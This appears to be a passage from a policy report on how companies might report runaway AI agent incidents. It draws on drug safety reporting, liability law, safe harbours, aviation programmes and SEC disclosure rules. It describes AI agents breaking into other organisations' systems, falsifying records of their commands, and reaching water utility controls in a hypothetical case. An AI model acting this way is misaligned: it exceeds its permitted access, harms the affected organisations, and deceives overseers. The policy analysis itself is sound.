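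Politics could also weaken the relay. The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026. The Americas supply 43.7 per cent of VigiBase's reports on the same count, so the database would shrink considerably if the country also stopped sharing its reports.

### Companies that held reports back

In 2012 British inspectors found that the Swiss company Roche had about 80,000 reports that nobody had checked for side effects. They came from an American programme that supported patients taking its drugs, and 15,161 of them recorded deaths. Many of those patients may have died of the illness being treated, and European regulators later concluded that the missing reports did not change the drugs' balance of benefit and risk. Roche said the failure was unintentional. The company had the evidence but had not read it, much like an AI developer with petabytes of logs.

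The case against GlaxoSmithKline was more serious. In the same year the British company pleaded guilty in the United States to failing to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certain safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia between 2001 and 2007. According to the Justice Department, the missing data included results from two studies that the company had carried out because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart. The plea was part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs and offences. A concern raised by European regulators thus failed to reach the American regulator, although the same company dealt with both.

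### Why most companies report anyway

A drug company cannot sell a medicine without a licence, which regulators can suspend or withdraw. Each company selling in the EU must appoint a qualified person who lives and works there and is responsible for drug safety, and must give regulators that person's contact details. *Directive 2010/84/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) also requires the company to keep a file describing its safety system ready for inspection. An inspection, rather than a tip or a patient's complaint, uncovered Roche's unread reports.

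Fines matter less than licensing and inspection. The EU can fine the holder of an EU-wide drug licence up to 5 per cent of its EU turnover. The AI Act's maximum fine for developers is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be more for many companies. But unlike drug companies, AI developers have no licence to lose, and nobody routinely inspects their logs for incidents they should have reported.

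Companies also receive information in return. In 2025 they downloaded 6.4 million reports from EudraVigilance, many of which other people had filed about their products. Since December 2025 EMA has automatically sent every company and national authority a record of how punctual its own reports were, which would be easy to copy for AI. In the United States, the FDA plans to accept whistleblowers' submissions through the same new platform as reports of side effects, so an employee who knows that data is being withheld would have somewhere to report it.

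The EU had less success in getting companies to look for signals themselves. In a pilot from 2018 to 2025, companies sent regulators 61 separate notifications of possible signals, and regulators confirmed one. Companies appear to be much more useful for supplying reports than for interpreting them.

### Would the same chain work for AI?

The clearest difference is speed. Drug companies have 15 days to report a serious reaction, the same time California gives AI developers to report a critical safety incident. That is tolerable for a drug, since a signal takes months to build up and a tablet can't spread harm from one country to another. But OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days. Drug regulators don't rely on the ordinary reporting chain for urgent problems. Under European guidelines, companies should notify regulators within three working days of establishing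 that a safety issue may need urgent action, and even that would have been slow for Hugging Face.

The small number of events is a harder obstacle. Mitiga's co-founder counted about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions, far too few for the information component to be useful, and nobody knows how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, so there is no "expected" figure to compare them with. Collecting a wider range of reports would change this, and a database would mean officials didn't have to read every one. EMA received almost 1.8 million reports in 2025, but software did the first sorting, so staff closely examined only 1,201 potential signals. If developers filed their near misses in the same way, analysts might notice that one version of a model looks for other people's access keys six times as often as the rest, long before any single case seemed worth a phone call.

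They could do that only with a shared vocabulary, which AI does not yet have. The EU's "serious incident", California's "critical safety incident" and the American agencies' "control incident" overlap but do not match, and none has a dictionary of behaviours comparable to MedDRA. Naming the product would also be harder for AI than for drugs. A migraine tablet has the same active ingredient in every country, while a developer may update a model every few weeks and customers can retrain it or connect it to their own tools. A useful AI form would need the exact version, the tools the agent could use, and a case number that the developer, the cloud provider and the victim all quoted. In the Larkspur example, officials in India and China could have used such a number to see that their two reports concerned one agent. E2B already has a field for a case's earlier identifier, but Barrett and colleagues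 could use it to link only about 65,000 pairs in all of VigiBase, so an optional field is not enough.

Lastly, a drug regulator that sees a signal can change the label, restrict the product or take it off the market. The EU AI Office can also restrict a model in serious cases, but the American authorities that receive voluntary reports have no comparable licensing power, and no regulator can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. The Uppsala centre, an independent foundation with around 200 staff that works under an agreement between Sweden and the WHO, cannot withdraw a drug itself and depends on national regulators to act on what it finds. An international alerting body for AI would also depend on regulators, but fewer of them would be able to act.

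The drug system is therefore a good model for Wong's proposed exchange of reports on failures and near misses. Because it collects many reports over a long time, it can find that a drug harms the liver even if it misses most cases, counts some twice and receives others late. An emergency alert, however, has to be right, or at least useful, the first time. The drug system also relies on governments to pass information on, as do the international systems for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and a runaway AI agent could finish its work before any government read the report.

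## Do liability and competition law discourage companies from reporting?

A company can also delay reporting while its lawyers assess the possible consequences. Fischer and Presta note that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. A report creates a dated document in which the company describes its own failure, and staying silent is usually lawful if the event falls below the legal thresholds.

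### What a company risks by reporting

Anyone harmed by an incident may sue, and a report gives them its date, its cause and something close to an admission. This evidence is especially useful to them while the law is unsettled. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to hold developers liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, consumer-protection rules or new statutes. The Act, the main American hacking law, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, so it is hard to apply if no employee intended the break-in. A plaintiff would therefore look for evidence that staff knew what an agent was doing and let it continue. In the Hugging Face case, an honest early report would have included the alarm of 27 June and the advice not to stop the run.

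On 5 November 2026 the US Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memorandum is mainly about misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, so an accidental escape is not an obvious target. But ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that one of the task force's leaders wants to use the department's legal tools as a deterrent and also to strengthen routine reporting on AI risks. A company's lawyers might worry that its reports would be used against it.

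A company that reports an incident can also lose its *legal privilege*, the right to withhold its confidential exchanges with lawyers and the documents it prepared for a lawsuit from an opponent. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One. Customers sued and asked for the outside investigators' report. The bank argued that the investigators had worked for its lawyers, but in 2020 a federal court ordered it to hand the report over, mainly because the bank would have commissioned much the same work anyway. The court also noted that the bank had given copies to four regulators, an accountant and about 50 employees. Most American appeals courts also hold that a company that shows a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from private opponents. Lawyers who know these cases may advise engineers to write less down, which would make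 later reports less informative.

Regulators may respond to a report with an investigation, as the EU AI Office did after OpenAI told it about the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic itself reported its model's visa applications, and Hoefer writes that the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure from all developers soon afterwards. An executive could conclude that reporting attracts attention, although officials would probably have asked questions anyway once these incidents became public.

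Companies may also hesitate to report because their reports could become public. The Australian parliament obtained OpenAI's messages to Services Australia, and they were in the public record about two months after OpenAI sent the first one. A fuller report might have described an unreleased model, its tools and the company's testing methods, all of which would interest rivals. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but such an exemption does not necessarily stop a legislature from demanding them. Shareholders may also sue under separate rules for listed companies.

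### When is reporting the cheaper choice?

A company that cared only about money would report if

R < p × C

where R is the expected cost of reporting, p is the chance that the incident comes to light anyway, and C is the total cost if it does and the company turns out to have concealed it.

Suppose a developer discovers that its agent copied files from a freight company three months ago. The figures here are invented. Reporting the incident would cost $20 million, made up of $7 million in claims, $3 million in fines and $10 million in investigation and lost customers. Staying silent would cost $60 million if someone found out. The developer puts the chance of that at 20 per cent, so silence has an expected cost of $12 million, which is cheaper than reporting.

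| Invented case | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Cost if found to have concealed | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | $20m | 20% | $60m | $12m | Silence |
| Safe harbour removes claims and fines | $10m | 20% | $60m | $12m | Report |
| Extra $50m penalty for concealment | $20m | 20% | $110m | $22m | Report |
| Better detection by outsiders | $20m | 40% | $60m | $24m | Report |
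| Safe harbour and penalty, but the incident is hard to find | $10m | 5% | $110m | $5.5m | Silence |

Without special rules, the developer would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in three (20 ÷ 60). A safe harbour lowers that threshold by reducing the cost of reporting, and a penalty lowers it by raising the cost of staying silent. Even together, the two measures may not be enough if outsiders have almost no way of noticing an incident (last row). Most near misses are of this type, because nobody was harmed and nobody is looking. At a 1 per cent chance of discovery, and without the extra penalty, staying silent has an expected cost of $600,000, which might be less than the lawyers' fees for preparing a report.

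A penalty for concealment can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company can conceal only what it knows. The penalty falls on a developer that searched its logs and kept quiet, but not on one that never searched. If a law punished OpenAI only for the weeks after its staff found the Medicare intrusion, other companies would have a reason not to look, unless the law also required them to keep their logs and check them.

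The real figures are rarely public, but Uber's case gives some idea of C. In 2016 the company paid hackers $100,000 to keep quiet about the theft of data on 57 million people. It later paid American states $148 million in a settlement, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and hiding a crime. The chance of discovery may be rising for AI developers, since CNA reports that some of the 2026 breakouts became public only after independent researchers found them.

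Companies probably calculate less carefully than the model assumes. OpenAI said it delayed in the Medicare case because it wanted to finish investigating, so immunity might not have shortened the wait at all. Anthropic reported the visa forms even though the State Department had apparently not worked out who sent them.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The main American safe harbour for warnings is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress passed in December 2015. It is often called "CISA 2015" but is separate from the agency CISA. The Act covers *cyber threat indicators*, such as a software flaw, a method of getting past a security control or a description of the harm done, and *defensive measures*, such as a rule for blocking an attack. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

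If a company meets the conditions, it gets several protections:

- Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the act of sharing. For warnings to the federal government, this generally applies only if the company uses the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security or one of the permitted alternatives.
- Exchanging the information with another company does not breach antitrust law.
- Giving it to the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection.
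- Officials cannot release it under public-records laws.
- Regulators cannot use it to take action against the company's lawful activities.

CNA adds that the Act protects companies that monitor their networks in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. Officials may still use the information they receive to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud and espionage.

If OpenAI had told CISA how its agents got into Hugging Face, much of that message would probably have counted as threat indicators. The agents' habit of falsifying records of their commands less clearly qualifies, and a report that a model had helped someone design a biological weapon would fall outside the Act. More importantly, the Act protects only the sharing of the warning, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the attack itself.

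Congress set the Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has since kept it in force with short extensions, the latest of which expires on 11 December 2026. Industry groups warned Congress in July that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws would be at risk without the Act's protections.

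The House of Representatives has voted to extend the Act to 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations are urging congressional leaders to keep the extension in the final bill. But in July a Senate vote to begin debating the bill failed, 50 to 46, in a dispute over military action involving Iran and the size of the budget. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, also insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A company lawyer asked to clear an urgent warning would first have to check whether the Act is still in force.

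The number of warnings in the government's automatic feed collapsed while the Act's legal protections were fully in force. Companies may refuse to share without a safe harbour, but they also need a reason to share, which a safe harbour does not provide.

### Can competitors talk?

Antitrust law punishes competitors who coordinate instead of competing, and American plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint policy statement in April 2014 that they did not think it was, or should be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Such information is usually technical, and knowing which internet address an attacker uses does not help a firm set its prices. The 2015 Act created an antitrust exemption for this sharing, but it does not cover price-fixing, dividing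 up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists and future business plans.

On a call between four developers and their cloud providers an hour after one developer loses control of an agent, the companies can safely exchange the agent's methods and the addresses it contacted. If one developer offers to postpone a product launch until the others have checked their own models, they are discussing competitive plans. If the cloud providers agree to stop serving the developer that lost control, they may face a boycott claim, even if the decision is a sensible safety measure. It is much safer legally for each company to hear the same facts and decide separately to cut off the agent.

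Antitrust law is therefore a weak reason for withholding a warning, though it gives companies more reason to hesitate over a joint response. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left less official advice on cooperation that goes beyond sharing technical data. In the EU, fines for anti-competitive agreements can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. NIS2 requires member states to let companies exchange cyber threat information, but it contains no exemption from competition law like the American one.

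### The advice of November 2026

On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force tried a quicker remedy than legislation. Its leaders advised federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. An unnamed official said the agencies' standards for punishing companies might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. The advice was a change of tone from the task force's October warning to developers.

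Accounts differ on who would benefit from the liability relief. Bloomberg reported that its purpose was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that suffer attacks in which AI overwhelms their defences. That would help a company in Hugging Face's position but not one in OpenAI's.

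The case for helping victims is fairly strong. Most of the 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms Reuters surveyed reported dramatic increases in breaches in October, many between 30 and 100 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Defences a regulator would have called reasonable in spring might have failed by autumn. The case for helping a developer that loses control of its own agent is weaker.

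The advice is a weak safe harbour because it does not bind agencies, private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Agencies usually have five years to seek federal civil penalties, so one could take no action on a report in 2027 and still penalise the company for the same facts in 2029. A cautious company would want a written promise that no agency will ever use the report against it.

### How aviation protects people who report

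Written promises of this kind exist in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same type of clearance and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, responded with a confidential reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator, so the FAA soon handed the programme to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has run since 1976. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report what went wrong to NASA, which returns the part of the form bearing their name, stamped with the date as proof of submission.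 Analysts remove identifying details, add the report to a public database and alert the FAA or an airport if the danger is urgent.

The FAA cannot use voluntary reports made to NASA in enforcement cases, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it still records the violation but waives the fine or licence suspension, provided that the person reported to NASA within ten days, did not act deliberately, showed no lack of competence and has no violation on record from the previous five years. The system does not cover accidents, which airlines must report immediately to the accident investigators.

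NASA's system protects individuals. Airlines have a separate programme, under which the FAA forgoes a fine if the airline discloses an inadvertent violation promptly and before the agency hears of it, stops it at once and makes a lasting fix. An AI developer's alert would be more like an airline's disclosure, but an engineer who was worried about a test and lacked management's support could use something like NASA's system.

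OpenAI would have passed some of these tests in the Medicare case, because the intrusion was unintentional and the company reported it before Services Australia noticed. But a ten-day limit, counted from the day the security team documented the incident, would have expired 19 days before the company sent its e-mail. Attaching a deadline to immunity gives a company's lawyers a reason to push for prompt reporting.

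### Negligence and victims

The main objection to safe harbours is that they shield careless companies, and the best evidence for this also comes from the airline programme. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. The FAA's local office accepted the disclosure, although the airline kept flying the same aircraft for more than a week. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. In 2008 the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, and the airline later settled for $7.5 million. The rules already required Southwest to stop at once, but the officials in charge did not enforce this condition.

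The objection is stronger for AI, because the American government is relying on lawsuits to make developers careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules, and that experts doubt whether existing law covers rogue agents. If immunity removed the lawsuits too, little would be left to punish a negligent developer, and a clinic that lost its records to a runaway agent would have to pay for the damage itself.

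Lawmakers can choose from several other safe harbour designs, including one that protects the report and leaves everything else open to the courts. CIRCIA, the American reporting law whose rule is still unfinished, takes this approach. Courts cannot admit a report made under it as evidence, and regulators cannot base enforcement solely on it, but victims can sue and demand the underlying logs. Under an amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), the Attorney General and the FTC could similarly use certain notices sent to them only for the amendment's provisions on injunctions (court orders), and could not release them to the public. This kind of protection would remove less of the $7 million in claims in the invented example, because the freight company could still prove its case from other evidence.

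Another design waives punishment for companies that report but still requires them to compensate victims. Under the Justice Department's leniency policy for cartels, the first company to confess can avoid criminal conviction, but it must do what it can to repay those it harmed. If it also helps the victims who sue, they can recover only their actual losses from it, not triple that amount. An AI version could waive fines for a developer that reported within a few days, told every victim and paid for the repairs.

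A fund could help victims who cannot prove fault or identify the developer. Since 1988 an American programme has compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove negligence, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A similar fund for AI would need a levy on developers and a way to decide whether an agent caused the loss, which is harder than linking an injury to a vaccine's known side effect.

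Kara's GovAI brief recommends piloting safe harbours, and a pilot would make sense given this uncertainty. The fairest starting point would be to protect companies almost completely when they report near misses. When they report incidents with victims, the protection would only stop the report itself from being used against them. A company that knowingly lied should get no protection in either case.

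### Which protections would hold abroad?

| Protection | Who must receive the report | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2015 Act | US federal government, or other companies and local governments | Lawsuits and antitrust claims over the sharing | Lawsuits over the incident |
| November 2026 advice | Federal agencies that follow it | Enforcement by those agencies | Private, state and foreign claims |
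| EU's NIS2 | The responsible national authority | Extra liability for the act of notifying | Fines for poor security |
| German data protection law | Data protection authority | Use of the notice to fine the company without its consent | Fines based on other evidence; private claims |
| Australia's limited-use rules | National cyber officials | Most regulatory and court use of what a victim company volunteers | Evidence from other sources |

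Each protection is limited internationally. The 2015 Act does not authorise companies to share with foreign powers, so an American developer that warned the Australian or Chinese government directly would get none of the Act's protections for that message. The antitrust exemption is not a defence in a European competition case.

Protection granted by the receiving country has a similar gap. If OpenAI had sent its Medicare notice to Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator, the limited-use rules of 2024 might have applied, but they were written for companies hit by an incident, and OpenAI's model had carried out the intrusion. Even if the rules did apply, they would not bind an American court, so a plaintiff in San Francisco could still ask OpenAI for its copy of the notice. Australian courts can be just as strict about privilege. In 2024 one rejected the telecoms company Optus's claim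 to privilege over an outside report on its data breach, much as the American court had done with Capital One.

Australia plans to make rapid incident notification compulsory for frontier developers, with significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement does not mention limited-use protection, which would serve as the safe harbour in the model. The review of the Medicare case had recommended exploring protections for those who report.

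An international alerting body could protect its own copy of a report fairly easily, because treaties commonly make the archives of international organisations inviolable, as a 1946 convention does for the United Nations. Copies held by the company and by every government that received the alert would be harder to protect. Member states would have to promise not to use an alert against its sender, while remaining free to act on facts they found for themselves. The international rules on civil aviation accident investigation are a partial precedent. They state that the sole purpose of an inquiry is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, but countries can still run a criminal case alongside it, and some do. Congress would probably have to write the promise into law before American developers could rely on it in court.

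## Must a listed company tell investors about an AI emergency?

A government's promise to keep a company's report secret cannot release the company from its duty to investors. Companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange have to publish important news promptly, so that insiders cannot profit from what other investors don't know. In an AI emergency, officials may want to delay the news, for example to give utilities a few days to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it. A developer could lawfully report an emergency to a government in confidence and still have to disclose it publicly the following week.

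### The American four-day rule

Companies listed in the United States use Form 8-K to announce major events between their regular reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, publishes these forms online. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has covered cyber incidents. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The deadline runs from that decision, not from discovery, so a company that honestly needs a week to decide has a week and four business days to file.

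A listed company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay". The SEC's Federal Register notice, *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (2023), gives examples of unreasonable delay, such as putting off a board committee's meeting or lengthening the internal deadlines for grading incidents. A company that knows someone has reached its most valuable data cannot put off the decision until it has all the other facts.

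The filing describes the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company. Companies can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper their response. The SEC dropped a proposal to require companies to say whether the incident was ongoing, which is one of the first things a foreign government would want to know.

### Can the company tell a government first?

The SEC wrote that a company may alert governments and similar companies immediately after discovering an incident, before deciding whether it is material, and that sharing a warning does not in itself count as making that decision.

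Some companies also believed that, once they had filed, they could tell nobody more than the filing contained. Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's corporation finance division, corrected them in *Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024), but reminded them that they still had to comply with Regulation FD, the American rule against selective disclosure. Under this rule, a company that gives material news to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, must make it public. A company can share details freely with recipients the rule does not cover, as the law firm Perkins Coie (2024) notes. These normally include government officials, although an official who traded on the news could break insider-trading law.

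Disclosure is more awkward when the recipient is a shareholder. A government may own shares in the company through a sovereign wealth fund, and cloud providers may own them too. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic and supply much of its computing. If Anthropic were listed and told Amazon that an agent had got loose in Amazon's data centres, it would be giving market-moving news to a shareholder. A written confidentiality agreement solves the problem, but the parties should sign it before the emergency.

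### The Attorney General's power to delay

The Attorney General can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add up to 60 days, but only for national security. The SEC must agree to any further extension.

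According to the Department of Justice's *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (2023), the test is whether publication would be dangerous, which is less common than a dangerous incident. The department expects that companies can usually describe what happened in terms general enough to be safe. It lists three situations in which a company might have grounds for delay:

- the attackers used a technique against which no well-known defence exists;
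- publication would expose a system holding sensitive US government information;
- publication would undermine repairs to critical infrastructure.

An American agency can also propose a delay, for instance to protect a secret source, if the company agrees. The department may hold back only part of the information.

Skadden's *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023) explains that a company must still file on the fourth business day if the Attorney General has not answered its request for a delay. The Justice Department therefore advises companies to contact the FBI, which handles these requests, well before they finish deciding whether an incident is material.

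### Has the SEC changed these rules in 2026?

As far as public documents show, the SEC had not changed its disclosure rules by early December, though it was under pressure to. In May 2025 American bank associations petitioned it to repeal Item 1.05, arguing that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to the government, according to LexBlog. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, announced a full review of Regulation S-K, the rulebook for companies' non-financial disclosures. Free Writings reports that five associations responded in April by asking the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, or else narrow it and add explicit legal protection for companies' forward-looking statements about cyber risks.

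The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* makes the related objection that disclosing an uncontained incident on a short deadline creates security risks. The SEC had considered this in 2023 and concluded that investors' need for timely news justified the remaining risk, partly because companies would not have to publish details that attackers could use.

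On 23 November, A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) described many other proposals, with final rules expected in early 2027. One would let companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. Form 8-K would then matter more, because an incident that a company decided not to announce could stay out of its filings for longer.

### When does a runaway agent count?

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence, on or through a company's information systems, that endangers those systems or the information in them. The definition includes accidents and events on systems the company rents. Several related events can be material together even if each is minor.

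By this definition, OpenAI would have had a cybersecurity incident in July, when its agents took over an internal service and changed settings in its rented cloud. The Medicare intrusion is different because the information at risk belonged to the Australian government, even though the model worked through OpenAI's systems. A medical model that recommended lethal doses would fall further outside the definition, since nobody's systems would be in danger. Hoefer describes the same distinction in the October federal guidance, where the AI system is the source of a control incident and a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Item 1.05 covers an incident only when the target belongs to the company or is a system the company uses.

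American law does not require companies to publish all material news immediately. Stock exchange rules do call for prompt release and could cover the medical model, but they leave companies more discretion than Item 1.05 does.

Whether an incident is material also depends on the size of the company. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so an incident that cost it $500 million would equal roughly 0.1 per cent of a year's sales. The three break-ins by Gemini in May probably meant little to Alphabet's shareholders, even if they mattered a great deal to the three companies. But the SEC refused to set a financial threshold, and it also counts reputational damage, lawsuits and investigations by foreign regulators. A report to the EU AI Office that led to an investigation could therefore help to make an incident material.

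### Which AI companies does this affect?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle are all listed on American exchanges. SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the Grok models, joined them earlier in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but that Altman had since signalled it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both private at the time of the July attack, so neither had to file a Form 8-K.

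Anthropic published its registration document, a Form S-1, on 26 October. It plans to list on Nasdaq, and trading was expected to start as early as the week before Thanksgiving, according to press reports cited in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Form 8-K duty begins only once the registration takes effect. Until then, a company must correct its prospectus if a serious incident makes it misleading.

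Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its IPO filing to risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, which ran to more than 250. Anthropic warned that its models might gain access to other organisations' systems, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what AI autonomy can lead to, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also described the 2025 spying campaign and said the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure.

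Anthropic warned that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. If so, a rival's emergency might be material to Anthropic's own shareholders, but Item 1.05 would not apply because the incident would be on the rival's systems.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic played down the danger and treated keeping models under control as a mundane problem. For an alert system, the bigger limitation is that risk disclosures mostly describe what might happen. A company can still get into trouble if it calls a risk hypothetical after the event has occurred. In 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC accused it of describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it already knew of two intrusions.

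### The European Union's market-abuse rules

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is broader. It requires a company to publish *inside information* that directly concerns it "as soon as possible". Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to move the share price significantly. The duty applies whatever the cause, so a dangerous medical model could trigger it just as easily as a break-in.

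The company can decide to delay without asking anyone, and explain itself to its financial regulator afterwards, if it meets three conditions:

1. Immediate publication would probably harm its legitimate interests.
2. The news does not contradict its latest public statement on the subject. This condition replaced a vaguer one, about misleading the public, in June 2026.
3. It can keep the news confidential.

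Under the second condition, a company that had publicly denied that its agent took any passwords could not delay correcting the denial once it learned it was false. An international alert makes the third condition harder to meet, because each additional government informed makes a leak more likely, and the company must publish as soon as a sufficiently accurate rumour shows that the information has leaked. A company can tell officials without telling the market only if those officials owe the company a duty of confidentiality. An international alerting body would therefore need binding secrecy rules for its staff.

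The duty applies to companies, such as the French cloud provider OVHcloud, that have asked for or agreed to trading on an EU market. The largest American AI companies are listed mainly in the United States, so Europeans who buy their shares depend on Form 8-K filings.

### The water pumps

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional cloud provider, is listed on Nasdaq. On a Monday its engineers discover that a customer's AI agent has taken over some of Larkspur's administrative software and used it to reach the pumps of water utilities in Ohio and Queensland. The agent exploited an unknown flaw in a remote-control program that hundreds of other utilities also use. The program's maker needs two weeks to fix the flaw.

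Larkspur phones CISA and the Australian authorities that morning. On Wednesday its managers conclude that the incident is material because large customers are threatening to leave. The Form 8-K is due the following Tuesday, six days before the fix.

Larkspur can omit the program's name and write that an agent reached some customers' control systems. That would once have been little help to an attacker, but in 2026 someone with a capable model could use it to search common pump software for the flaw. Publication would also do some good. A stock-market filing is a crude alert, but it reaches every country at once, so a utility in Chile or Kenya that no government had warned might read the news and check its pumps.

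The case fits two of the Justice Department's grounds for delaying disclosure, the lack of a defence and the repairs to critical infrastructure. If Larkspur calls the FBI on Monday, the Attorney General has eight days to decide. The outcome would be less certain if the agent had reached only the Queensland utilities. The guidelines refer to "any critical infrastructure", which might include Australian pumps, but they provide for requests only from companies and US agencies, so Australian officials would have to persuade one of them to ask for a delay.

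Fear of panic is a weaker reason to delay disclosure, because it is not among the listed grounds and the rule allows for investors selling their shares on bad news. If residents might empty the shops of bottled water, the utility would probably help more by stating, when it files, that the supply is safe than by keeping a secret that could leak.

### What could replace forced publication?

| Remedy | How it would work | Weakness in the Larkspur case |
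|---|---|---|
| Repeal Item 1.05, as the banks ask | Companies would publish under more general rules | Utilities that nobody has warned might hear nothing for weeks |
| Automatic delay | Alerting a named authority would buy a fixed number of days | Companies might send alerts to buy time |
| Trading halt | The exchange would suspend the shares until the news is out | The halt itself would show that something is wrong |
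| Request from an international body | The body would ask the company's home government to delay publication | The body would have to check the facts within days |

In 2023 the SEC introduced a form of automatic delay for telecoms companies that lose certain customer data, allowing them to wait up to seven business days after notifying the Secret Service and the FBI before they file. The same allowance would delay Larkspur's filing by only one day, from Tuesday to Wednesday, because the seven days would start on the first Monday. An automatic delay that covered the repair would have to last at least ten business days, which is a long time for investors to trade without the information.

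A request from an international body is more promising if it feeds into the existing power instead of creating a second one, because governments are unlikely to let a foreign organisation control what their own investors learn. The Attorney General would still decide. The Justice Department's guidelines do not have the force of law, so the department could add foreign governments and an international body to the list of those who may ask, without waiting for Congress. In the EU, the company decides, so a written request from the body could be evidence of a legitimate interest in waiting.

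Any such delay would also increase the number of people who could trade on the secret. The SEC cited evidence that employees, attackers and others exploit the period before publication. An international alert could add hundreds of officials in dozens of countries to those who know. The body would therefore need to record who received the alert, forbid them to trade, and set a date on which the company publishes even if the repair is unfinished.

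## What can stop a company from alerting a foreign government?

Stock-market rules can force a company to disclose an emergency publicly sooner than governments would like. Other laws forbid companies to send certain information abroad. Even without a law, officials can discourage a warning by giving a company reason to fear their reaction. A company that knows what a law covers can write its alert to comply, but it can only guess what officials will object to.

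### American export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls what American companies may send abroad. Its rules cover goods, software and *technology*, which means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An e-mail can therefore be an export, and so can a conversation with a foreign national in the United States, because sharing controlled technology with that person counts as exporting it to their home country.

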